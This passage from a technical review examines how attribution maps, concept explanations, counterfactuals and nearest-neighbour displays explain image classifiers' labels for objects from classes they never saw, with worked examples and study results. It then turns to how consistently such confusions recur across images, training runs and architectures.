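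A feature that supports every class equally can be even more misleading. Suppose the network had a fourth feature, a closed outline, that added 3 to all three logits. It would make the largest contribution to the circle logit and so look like the main reason for the label, but it wouldn't affect the label because it would leave the differences between the logits unchanged.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. Ordinary LRP produced the same map for both labels, marking both animals. A contrastive version marked only the zebra for the label "zebra".

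In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how often Grad-CAM and similar methods highlight much the same pixels for two different classes. For each correctly labelled ImageNet photograph, they made maps for the network's two most probable classes and compared the top 5% of pixels in each. With Grad-CAM, they found no evidence that the typical overlap was below half for a ResNet, a VGG network or a ConvNeXt. The overlap was below half for a DenseNet, but not when they took the maps from a different layer.

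Maps for two labels can overlap heavily and still be accurate. The hexagon's corners affect both the circle and the square logit, in opposite directions, so both maps should mark them. The sign of each contribution matters as much as its location, and Grad-CAM leaves out negative contributions.

CASE reduces the overlap by removing the part of a class's gradient that it shares with the three classes most often confused with it. With CASE, the typical overlap was below half for all four networks. However, CASE chooses those three classes from the network's errors on known classes, and Williamson and colleagues tested it only on known classes. For an unseen object, the strongest competitor might be a class that the network almost never confuses with the assigned label. It would make more sense to use the class with the second-highest logit for that picture.

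With integrated gradients or Shapley values, the analyst can subtract one class's map from the other's, provided both use the same baseline. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction has to come before the ReLU, which removes negative values. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) describes Contrast-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM adapted to such comparisons.

If several labels are nearly tied, explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit compares the chosen class c with all the others at once. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports this approach. The gradient of the probability is

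gradient of p_c = p_c × sum over k of p_k × (gradient of s_c − gradient of s_k)

Each competitor k is weighted in proportion to its probability. For the hexagon, the comparison with "square" gets a weight of 0.32 and the comparison with "triangle" 0.11. This weighting could suit pictures such as the rangoli, whose labels were scattered over many classes. But when the network is almost certain of a label, the other probabilities are close to zero, and so are the gradients.

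### Concepts instead of pixels

Even a contrastive map shows only where the evidence is. If it marks part of the hexagon's outline, the classifier could be responding to the angle, the line thickness or the contrast with the background. Concept-based explanations instead split a score among directions in the network's features, which people can try to name by looking at example pictures. These explanations have a similar purpose to the sparse-autoencoder features from the plant-pot study.

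In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) applied this to pairs of ImageNet classes. They collected a ResNet-50's last-layer activations for one class and used an algorithm to find ten concepts whose combinations approximately rebuild those activations. They then used integrated gradients to divide the difference between two logits among the concepts.

For beagles and English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, several concepts strongly raised both logits and so had little effect on the difference between them. One of the beagle concepts counted towards "foxhound". When the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, a less similar dog, more of the concepts clearly counted towards "beagle". Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts for a pair changed the difference in logits more than removing two random ones.

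All these tests used known classes. For an unseen object, the concepts could leave out features that affect the label. Visser and colleagues take their concepts from pictures of the first class in the pair. Concepts taken from circles would probably not include corners, because circles have none, and the explanation would then miss the −3.6 that corners contribute to the hexagon's margin. The method also allows concepts from the other class or from both, which would help here. A feature that neither class has would still be missing.

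Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) used unfamiliar pictures in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*. They trained a classifier on 50 kinds of animals, paired it with out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, and asked why a detector accepts some pictures labelled "dolphin" and flags others as unfamiliar.

The two most important concepts for "dolphin" looked like dolphin skin and the wavy surface of the sea. Choi and colleagues averaged the concept scores of real dolphin pictures that the detector had accepted. The detector tended to accept other pictures with a similar pattern of scores and flag those with a very different one. For "collie", the main concepts were furry dog skin and an oval dog face. The detector wrongly accepted one picture from a collection of scenes because it scored as high for fur as a normal collie picture, and it did show dog fur.

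To check how much of a detector's performance the concepts capture, Choi and colleagues rebuilt the network's features from the concept scores alone and ran the detector on the result:

detection completeness = (best AUROC using only the concepts − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

For a detector that uses the highest softmax probability, concepts learned only to reproduce the classifier's labels scored 0.77, compared with 0.96 for concepts learned for both the labels and the detector. The first set still kept nearly 98% of the classifier's above-chance accuracy on known animals. A set of concepts can therefore explain the labels of familiar objects well enough but leave out information that matters for unfamiliar ones.

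Choi and colleagues took their unfamiliar test pictures from collections of scenes and textures and did not hold out any of the animal classes, so the study doesn't show which concepts would lead a network to label a manatee "dolphin". The explanations also concern the detector's decision rather than the label, though the same scores could offer a clue about the label. If a picture of empty sea labelled "dolphin" scored high for waves and low for skin, its label would probably depend on context, as with the faces that AlexNet labelled "seat belt".

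### What would change the label

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different in a picture for the network to choose another label. Goyal and colleagues find one by copying parts of a picture that the network labels "square", for example, into one that it labels "circle". The network's convolutional layers turn each picture into a grid of features. A program tries replacing each cell of the circle's grid with each cell of the square's and keeps the replacement that most raises the probability of "square". It repeats this until the label changes.

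One of their tests closely resembles the invented network's task of labelling circles, squares and triangles. Each picture was a three-by-three grid with a red, green or blue shape in one cell. The small network they trained labelled every test picture correctly, and the method picked the right cells in both pictures every time. The test was easy because only one cell in each picture contained a shape. Swapping the whole shape also doesn't show which of its properties matter. The test used only known classes, with no new shape such as a hexagon.

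On handwritten digits, the swaps were more informative because each cell covered only part of the digit. In one example, the program replaced empty background with a stroke from a 4, which made the label "4" more likely. The method can therefore identify something the picture lacks. This may be useful for unseen objects if, as Dietterich and Guyer propose, missing features lower their logits.

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much the method's answer depends on the comparison, using photographs of birds. When they used different pictures of the same alternative species, the method picked the same cell of the original picture 78% of the time. When they changed the alternative species, this fell to 42%. The explanation for an assigned label likewise depends on which other label the analyst compares it with.

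### The nearest training examples

Another way to explain a label is to show the unfamiliar picture next to the training pictures it most resembles. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, tested this on unseen classes by training a network on the digits 0 to 5 and showing it the digits 6 to 9. Their program finds the closest training pictures with the assigned label and the closest ones from every other class, measuring distance in the network's last-layer features.

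In their example, the network labelled an 8 as "3". The display showed the most similar 3s, but the 8 was closer to the 2s in the network's own features, so its label didn't match the nearest class. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' results for digits, where the label matched the nearest class only about half the time.

Stoica and colleagues take the closer 2s as a sign that the network is uncertain. The 2s could also be closer because ordinary distance counts all features equally, while the last layer weights them differently for different classes. Elongation, for instance, affects the hexagon's distance from a stored circle or square but not the choice between those labels. A display of neighbours shows what an object resembles, which may not be what determined its label. Stoica and colleagues show only individual examples of the display and leave studying how well it helps users to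 future work.

### Shapes as the parts of a picture

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides a picture into shapes before calculating Shapley values. It collects the connected dark and bright regions at every level of brightness and fills in any holes. These regions form a tree, because any two are either separate or nested. Each region is given one of eight sizes and one of six names: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex. The method then replaces different combinations of shapes with mid-grey to estimate how much each shape contributes to the class logit.

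For example, an elongated shape covering 30% to 40% of the picture might add 0.41 to the score. Descriptions like this mean the same thing in every picture, so an analyst can average the results over many pictures. For an unseen class, the averages could show whether objects assigned the same label all got it because of the same kind of shape.

Nested shapes make the numbers harder to interpret. A small shape stays visible as long as a larger shape around it is visible, so it can affect the score only when all the larger shapes around it are hidden. Prabhakaran and colleagues also expect the method to work less well when a network relies on fine textures.

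MorphoSHAP was tested on five datasets, including ImageNet photographs, galaxies and satellite images, but no tests on unseen classes were reported. In a study with 43 people, participants chose its explanations as the easiest to interpret in 60% of trials, compared with 15% for Grad-CAM. This is evidence that people like the format, not that the explanations correctly describe the network.

The method would also do little to explain the label of a plain hexagon on a plain background. The whole hexagon would be a single shape, probably named "polygon", and its Shapley value would just be the change in the logit when grey replaces it. To separate the effect of the corners from that of the curvature, one would need to make new drawings, such as a series of hexagons with increasingly rounded corners, and record both the circle and the square logit for each.

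## Can attribution maps be trusted on objects the network has never seen?

Suppose a classifier labels a hexagon "circle" and the attribution map for "circle" marks the hexagon. This shows that the network found something circular in the hexagon only if a map for a label that doesn't fit would have looked different, and often such a map looks much the same.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution maps on models that connect pictures with text, including CLIP and SigLIP. The study used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. It made maps for things that were in the photographs and things that were not, then measured how well each map overlapped the outlined objects. Across nine combinations of model and mapping method, maps for absent things scored between 70% and 97% as high as maps for present things. Even a random map would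 overlap the object a little, so these percentages somewhat exaggerate the similarity. But in the worst case, maps for absent things scored 36.7 out of 100 and maps for present things scored 37.7.

Their explanation is geometric. These models turn each class name into a vector of length 1, and most mapping methods are linear in that vector, or nearly so. The vector for class B splits into a part that points along class A and a remainder, so the map splits in the same way:

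map for B = cos(θ) × (map for A) + (map for the part of B not shared with A)

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. Over all pairs of ImageNet class names, cos(θ) averaged 0.59 and was never zero. A map for "sheep" on a picture of a dog therefore contains a weaker copy of the map for "dog", which the rest of the "sheep" map may strengthen or cancel.

Bilgiç and colleagues reduce the problem by removing from B's vector whatever it shares with a list of related words. With the corrected maps, 200 study participants were better at identifying which class a map was for. For an unseen class, though, the correction could remove the features that led to the label. If a classifier without a "zebra" label calls a zebra "horse", it probably does so because of features the two animals share. If "zebra" is on the list of related words, the corrected map would leave those features out.

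### Maps of clothing from networks trained on other things

A more direct test compares a network that was trained on a kind of object with networks that weren't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing on black. They made maps of these pictures with a network trained on them and with three other networks, one trained on handwritten digits, one on birds and dogs, and one on ImageNet. The bird-and-dog network had eight layers, was trained on about 8,600 photographs, and correctly labelled 94% of its own test pictures.

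They compared 15 attribution methods. Some use gradients, some cover parts of the picture and fit a simple model to the results (LIME and KernelSHAP), and others change how signals flow backwards through the network (including variants of LRP). For each method, they measured the similarity between the maps from the familiar and unfamiliar networks in two ways. Structural similarity compares how two pictures look and is 1 if they are identical. Rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels and is 1 if the orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives both numbers for six of the methods, averaged over 190 pictures.

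| Method | Digit network: look / order | Bird-and-dog network: look / order | ImageNet network: look / order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 |
| VarGrad (how much gradients vary under noise) | 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.03 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.41 / 0.03 | 0.72 / 0.07 | 0.38 / −0.05 |
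| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| Pattern Attribution | 0.77 / 0.01 | 0.36 / −0.01 | 0.12 / 0.07 |

A network trained only on digits can produce an attribution map of a shirt that looks much like the map from a network trained on shirts. But for most attribution methods, the two maps' rankings of pixel importance are nearly unrelated.

Both can be true because two maps can mark the same areas but rank the pixels within them differently. In the clothing pictures, most maps probably mark the garment because there is little else to mark on the black background. Differences between the networks might be clearer in cluttered photographs.

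The similarity makes a sensible-looking map poor evidence that the network was trained on that kind of object. The unfamiliar network's map isn't necessarily wrong, since both networks may respond to the garment's outline. The underlying numbers may be more informative than the picture. *GAIA* (2023) reports that far fewer gradients are exactly zero for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, a difference that someone looking at a coloured map would probably miss.

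### What people conclude from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw four dogs at a time, with the network's labels and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. In one condition, a sound network trained on ten breeds labeled dogs of other breeds, which makes this one of the few user studies with unseen classes. Participants did not recommend the classifier, but they based their decision on its wrong labels rather than on the maps. They also rejected, for the same reason, a network trained on scrambled labels and one whose last layer the researchers had reset.

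Participants were less sure about a network that had learned to recognise breeds by the backgrounds of the pictures. Its labels were presumably mostly right, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the maps were the main sign of the problem. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound network, though some participants still recommended the flawed one.

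Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the labels because dog breeds are familiar. They also asked whether the classifier was fit for sale, not why it chose a particular wrong label. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) came closer to the second question in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. LRP maps helped their participants notice some of the features that a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. Someone who understood why hexagons get the label "circle" should at least sometimes be able to predict the label of the next unfamiliar shape.

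### Networks with known workings

To say that a map is wrong, you have to know what the network used. Training the network on specially designed pictures isn't enough to ensure this. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that reached 100% training accuracy on pictures with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, but used only the ones at the edge. They therefore designed networks and set every weight by hand.

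Their main network reports which of several target colours covers the most pixels. For a target colour with red, green and blue values R, G and B, a detector computes

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where I_R(r) is 1 if the pixel's red value is exactly R and 0 otherwise, and likewise for green and blue. If all three values match, C is 3 − 2 = 1. If only two match, it is 0. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the count becomes the logit for that colour. Every pixel of a target colour counts equally, so the researchers know what a correct map looks like.

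Integrated gradients and occlusion both passed the test when the baseline was the pictures' true background, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black, the default in many tools. Nobody knows the true baseline for a photograph of an unseen object. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, found the right pixels but often confused evidence for a class with evidence against it. This error would make a hexagon's corners look like evidence for "circle".

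Zhang and colleagues then gave the network unpredictable responses to colours that it wasn't designed for. They added channels that respond only when no known colour matches:

extra channel = ReLU(1 − sum of C over the known colours)

These channels feed into the counting layers through random connections, so a pixel in an unknown colour can now change any of the logits, even if it resembles none of the classes.

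This matters for a common way of testing maps, in which a program removes or restores pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how the score changes. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by three such tests and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answers. When the unpredictable responses were switched on, the rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02 for inserting pixels, from 0.61 to 0.47 for deleting them, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a third test. A large change in the score may mean the removed pixels mattered, or just that the altered picture is strange.

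The random connections are a design choice, and trained networks may respond more regularly to strange inputs. For example, Kang and colleagues found that trained networks drift towards a constant guess. But trained networks also react to the alterations themselves.

### Covering part of a picture creates a second unfamiliar picture

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels can make LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. In one of its examples, reproduced in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a flatworm labels such as "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", whether the researchers blacked out the most important regions, the least important ones or random ones. The randomly masked picture looked somewhat like a crossword. Masking can also bias predictions towards one particular label. In *Missingness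 Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant parts of medical scans pushed predictions towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible.

An unseen object is already unfamiliar before it is covered, so the occlusion map mixes the network's response to the object with its response to the patch. This can reverse the conclusion in the invented network. Suppose each of the hexagon's six corners contributes 0.1 to its corner feature, for a total of 0.6. The circle logit exceeds the square logit by 6 × (curvature − corners), which is 0.6. Erasing one corner cleanly would raise this margin to 1.2, correctly showing that the corner counted against "circle". But if a grey square covers the corner and its own corners add 0.3, the corner feature rises to 0.8 and the margin falls to −0.6. The label changes to "square", and the occlusion map wrongly shows the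 hidden corner as supporting "circle".

One way around the problem is to use a vision transformer, which allows the hidden patches to be dropped instead of painted over. The 2022 study found that this greatly reduced the bias. Another option is inpainting, in which a second program fills the gap with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) favours inpainting because the result is closer to real pictures.

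Inpainting can also restore what it was meant to remove. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), a program that was supposed to replace three rose hips with background redrew them from traces left at the edge of the gap. Enlarging the gap by a few pixels fixed this. Hiding one corner of a hexagon leaves two straight sides pointing at the gap, so the program might redraw the corner. It might also fill the gap with something more typical of its training pictures, which would make the object more familiar as well as removing a part.

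### Confident labels from scattered pixels

People usually trust a map more when it marks something meaningful. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, give reason to doubt this habit. They looked for a smallest set of pixels S that is enough, on its own, to keep the network confident in its label c:

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S replaced by the average pixel value, f_c is the probability of the label, and τ is a threshold such as 99%. On CIFAR-10, the networks needed less than 5% of the pixels on average to stay 99% confident, and to a person those pixels look like scattered dots.

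In a related test, Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of each image's pixels that best preserved each network's confidence. One kind of network, ResNet18, labelled 94.8% of these reduced images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than guessing. Four people who were shown the selected pixels labelled 19.2% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

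The pattern also appeared on ImageNet, where a network needed about 9% of an image's pixels on average to stay 90% confident. In one image of a pizza, those pixels were mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and in one of a giant panda, they included bamboo. A network like this might label any round object on a table "pizza", much as AlexNet labelled a plate "toilet seat".

A picture that is 95% blank is itself unlike the pictures the network was trained on, so the experiment shows which pixels are enough for the prediction, but not which ones the network used in the full picture. Carter and colleagues argue that the dots carry real information about the classes, because new networks trained only on such dots did almost as well as networks trained on full pictures. But the program chose the dots using the score for the predicted class, so their positions could reveal the label, which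 may explain part of that success.

All these tests used classes the networks were trained on, but they still weaken the case for judging a map by whether it makes sense to people. If a network relies on evidence that is meaningless to people, an accurate map will look meaningless too, and a tidy map of a hexagon may be less accurate than a messy one.

### Chest X-rays from new hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a much larger test of whether sensible-looking maps go with correct decisions. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, they trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia.

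They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. At the training hospital, enrichment was about as good as guessing at separating correct findings from false alarms, with an AUROC of 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer. If sensible maps went with correct decisions, enrichment should have been higher for correct findings. The networks' own confidence separated the two groups better, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.66.

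Chapagai and colleagues then added enrichment to a confidence-based error detector fitted at the training hospital. The results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUROC for either network at any site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered AUROC by 0.023, because more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. Refitting the detector with local labels improved the detection of some missed findings by 0.02 to 0.05, but didn't help with false alarms.

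The convolutional network's structure helps explain why maps of errors look sensible. Its last layer averages the features over all positions in the picture, so the values of the class map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, must satisfy

sum of the map = number of positions × (logit − constant)

A high score therefore always comes with strong evidence somewhere in the map. In a false alarm, that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding. Likewise, when such a network labels a lone hexagon "circle", most of the evidence almost has to lie on the hexagon, because the image contains little else.

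The study tested new hospitals, where only the patients, equipment and mix of cases changed. It did not test unseen classes, because every finding had its own label. It also reduced each map to a single number, so other properties of the maps might be better indicators of whether a decision is right. But "the map is on the hexagon" is the same kind of argument as "the map is on the chest", and knowing that the map was on the chest turned out to be little help in judging whether the decision was right.

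### Maps that exposed a planted shortcut

Defenders of attribution maps can point to tests in which the maps revealed a flaw that researchers had planted. Adebayo and colleagues retrained their bird-and-dog network with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the skies and bamboo forests. All the attribution methods gave weight to the background. Their maps scored 0.78 to 0.98 for similarity to a mask made from the same method's map of the background alone. Against a stricter mask that weighted the whole background equally, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

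In a newer example, from *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers retrained a vision transformer with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses. A separate program that draws attribution maps had never encountered the circle, and at first it marked ordinary features of the picture. The researchers then adjusted this program to the retrained transformer for up to five rounds, and its map moved towards the circle.

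In both cases, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also tested users who didn't. In their study of 200 people, no explanation led uninformed participants to clearly reject a network that relied on a planted shortcut. Among participants who had been warned, only those with a concept-based explanation rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

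The false alarms in the 2022 study matter more for unseen objects, because they show that a map can highlight a new object that has almost no influence on the label. The researchers added a small text tag to pictures and made maps with networks that did not rely on it. The tag is an unfamiliar object to such a network, but the maps marked it anyway. For dog breeds, gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to a mask covering only the tag, compared with 0.71 for a network that did rely on the tag.

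Maps also sometimes miss a real cause. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks to change their label whenever a picture contained a certain patch, such as a smiley face. They tried 16 attribution methods on pictures with the patch, and most struggled to mark it better than a simple edge detector did.

### Checks for reading a map

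A basic check is to reset some of the network's weights to random values and make the map again. Resetting the last layer makes the labels arbitrary, so a map that explains the label should change. When Adebayo and colleagues reset an ImageNet network layer by layer from the top, the maps from guided backpropagation, Pattern Attribution and some variants of LRP barely changed. Such maps can't explain why "circle" scored higher than "square", because those scores depend on the final layers. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, since the chest X-ray maps passed it and still didn't reveal errors.

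Using several methods helps if they can fail in different ways. In the X-ray study, LIME often disagreed with Grad-CAM and SHAP about how concentrated the evidence was, which someone using only one method would have missed. But methods can also agree because they share a mistake, as when integrated gradients and occlusion both use a black baseline, so it helps to try more than one baseline. The map should also look different from a map for a label the network did not choose and from the output of a plain edge detector, so both are worth comparing with it. If the maps for "triangle" and "circle" mark the hexagon in the same way, with the same signs, they don't explain why the network chose one label over the other.

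The strongest check is to change the highlighted part and see whether the logits change as the map predicts. This is easy with drawings, because the experimenter can redraw the shape instead of covering it. If the map shows that the hexagon's corners count against "circle", rounding them should increase the margin of "circle" over "square". In the invented network, lowering the corner feature from 0.6 to 0.3 raises this margin from 0.6 to 2.4, even if the curvature stays the same. For a photograph, the closest equivalent is probably to remove an area slightly larger than the highlighted part and inpaint it.

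Each change needs a control, which is a change of the same size and kind to a part that the map leaves unmarked. The experimenter should write down the predicted direction of the effect first, then record the logits of the assigned label and its closest competitor over many pictures. If the control changes the margin between the two logits just as much, the network may be reacting to the editing and not to the marked part.

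## Does a confusion found with one unseen shape hold for other shapes and other networks?

Suppose careful tests confirm that a network labels hexagons "circle" because of their curvature. That result covers one shape, one trained network and one list of labels. It might not hold for different drawings of hexagons, a different unseen shape, a different network or a different set of known classes. The confusion can persist under one of these changes and disappear under another, so each change needs its own test and its own measure.

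### Other images of the same class

Suppose the network labels 80 of 100 new hexagons "circle", 15 "square" and 5 "triangle". The simplest measure is the share of the most common label, here 80%. If the program drew the hexagons independently, the standard error of this share is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the true share for such drawings is probably between 72% and 88%.

The share doesn't reflect how the other labels are spread. Entropy does:

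normalised entropy = −(sum over labels of q × log q) / log K

Here q is the share of each label and K is the number of known classes. The entropy is 0 if every image gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. For these hexagons it is 0.56. If the other 20 had all been labelled "square", the most common label would still cover 80%, but the entropy would be 0.46. Entropy is most useful when labels are scattered over many classes, as Ponde and colleagues found for the rangoli pictures.

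Both measures depend on which images the researcher picks, because members of one class can differ a lot. Sasli and Coughlin (2026), in *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, withheld classes from five datasets. One of them, Gravity Spy, contains 22 kinds of noise burst, called "glitches", from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. An anomaly detector first flagged the members of the withheld class that looked unfamiliar. After the researchers added one random example of the class to the training set, the new classifier recognised 69% of the flagged members but only 24% of the others. Similarly, results from a test on only the most striking hexagons might not hold for other hexagons.

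### Why one shape is one observation

Testing a classifier on a thousand hexagons shows precisely how it labels hexagons but gives almost no information about how it labels stars. The hexagons all have the same outline, so anything peculiar to that outline affects every result.

Suppose a rule predicts the label of any unseen shape from its outline, and a researcher tests it on 100 drawings each of five shapes. The rule is right for 80% of the hexagons, 10% of the stars, 95% of the octagons, 30% of the hearts and 35% of the crosses, for an average of 50%. Treating the 500 drawings as independent gives a 95% range of 46% to 54%. But the five results have a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is 36 / √5 = 16 points. With only five shapes, the 95% range is about 5% to 95%.

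In general,

(standard error)² = B / C + W / (C × n)

where C is the number of unseen classes, n is the number of images of each, B is the variance between classes and W is the variance within them. Extra images of the same classes shrink only the W term. Unlimited drawings of these five shapes would leave the standard error at 0.16. Spreading the same 500 drawings over 20 shapes would cut it to about 0.08, provided the new shapes vary as much as the old ones. Polygons with eight, nine and ten sides would add less, because they are nearly the same shape.

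Real classes vary this much. For example, Yang and colleagues' nearest-category accuracy ranged from 27% with one digit removed to 76% with another. Sasli and Coughlin allow for such variation by resampling whole classes when they calculate their ranges. In a dataset of heart recordings, they withheld 11 classes a total of 35 times, with different sets of known classes, and counted the results as 11 observations, not 35.

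Results for one class can depend heavily on luck in training. In Gravity Spy, recognition averaged over the 22 kinds of glitch was 0.17 lower when the classifier learned from ten examples chosen by the anomaly detector than when it learned from ten random ones. That average was fairly stable, but recognition of a single kind with the detector's examples had a standard deviation of 0.15 between training runs, so a result for one kind could easily have been an accident.

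The number of images in a test set can therefore be a poor guide to how many unseen classes it covers. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the set that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand has 5,879 images but only 64 unseen classes, while ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 mislabelled images from 522 classes. Their set covers a wide range of objects, but with barely more than one image per class on average, it can't show whether a class consistently gets the same label.

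### Other training runs and architectures

Training the same design twice on the same pictures produces two different networks, because training involves chance. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) separated three sources of chance: the starting weights, the order of the training pictures, and small variations in how the graphics processor does its arithmetic. Two runs made identical predictions when all three were fixed, but disagreed on some test pictures when any one of them varied.

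The share of pictures on which two networks agree can look impressive when one label is common anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the networks' labels were independent but each network kept its usual proportions of labels. If both networks label 80% of hexagons "circle", 15% "square" and 5% "triangle", they would agree on 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 66.5% by chance. Agreement on 85% of the drawings then gives a κ of 0.55.

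*LAION-C* (2025) explains a common version of this measure, error consistency, which compares which pictures each classifier gets right. It is undefined for unseen classes because both networks are always wrong, so p_o and p_e are both 1 and κ becomes zero divided by zero. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions a proposal that avoids this problem by applying kappa to the labels themselves, as in the hexagon example.

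The two networks can share a confusion even when κ is zero. If they agreed on exactly 66.5% of the hexagons, each would still label most of them "circle", but they would agree on individual drawings no more often than expected by chance.

For a larger group of networks, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, define an agreement score for each picture:

agreement = largest share of the networks that give the picture the same label

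Researchers trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested them on random noise, computer-generated pictures, photographs of indoor scenes and ImageNet's own test pictures. The networks always agreed with each other more often than if they had picked labels at random, and they agreed more as the pictures became more natural and more like the training set.

Random labelling is a very weak baseline, however. If 27 networks chose among 1,000 labels at random, they would all give different labels for about 70% of the pictures. Networks that shared a default label for noise would agree much more often, even without responding to any particular picture. The indoor photographs are also an imperfect test of unseen classes. ImageNet has labels such as "library" and "barbershop", so the networks may sometimes have agreed on a correct answer. The experiment is good evidence that networks don't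 label unfamiliar pictures independently, but it doesn't show how often they share a label for an object from an unseen class.

Networks may agree less on drawn shapes than on photographs. Hacohen and colleagues also found that networks learn to classify the pictures in a dataset in much the same order, even when they have different architectures or train on different random parts of the data. This held for every real dataset they tried but not for some artificial image sets they constructed, although the networks learned those successfully too. A researcher who works with circles and squares therefore can't assume that a second network will behave like the first, and should train several.

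More recent measurements mostly concern known classes. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 disagreed little on new test pictures. Networks that memorised random labels or random pixels behaved very differently, which suggests that agreement comes from patterns that all the networks can learn. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement on unfamiliar data rose linearly with agreement on familiar data. This relationship appears only in some cases, but if it held for unseen classes, researchers could estimate agreement on them in advance.

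Different architectures can also share one specific confusion. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) studies classifiers that label each pixel in images recording many wavelengths of light. In one run, all ten architectures mislabelled the same 1,779 pixels. Of these wrong labels, 83% (14,842) put one particular class in place of another, while only 424 made the reverse mistake. Every architecture mislabelled 1,156 of the 1,779 pixels in all five runs. Errors made by only one architecture were spread across the scene. The shared confusion came from the light spectrum, so changing the architecture helped little. An unseen class that closely resembles one known class might likewise get the same label from many networks.

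*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) divides the disagreement between families of networks by the disagreement within them, which is one way to tell whether the architecture matters. If two ResNets disagreed on 10% of hexagons, but a ResNet and an EfficientNet disagreed on 30%, the ratio would be 3 and the architecture would probably matter. The same calculation would work for unseen classes, but there seem to be no published figures for them from 2025 or 2026. Ponde and colleagues used two networks in the rangoli test, but they compared how scattered the labels were, not whether both networks gave the same picture the same label.

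### Pictures chosen because they fooled one network

The best-known evidence that networks share weaknesses on unseen classes is ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 pictures. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, removed every picture that belonged to the usual 1,000 classes from a much larger version of ImageNet. They ran a ResNet-50 on the rest, kept the pictures it labeled with high confidence, and selected clear ones by hand. The pictures include a *T. rex*, which looks like the known class "triceratops".

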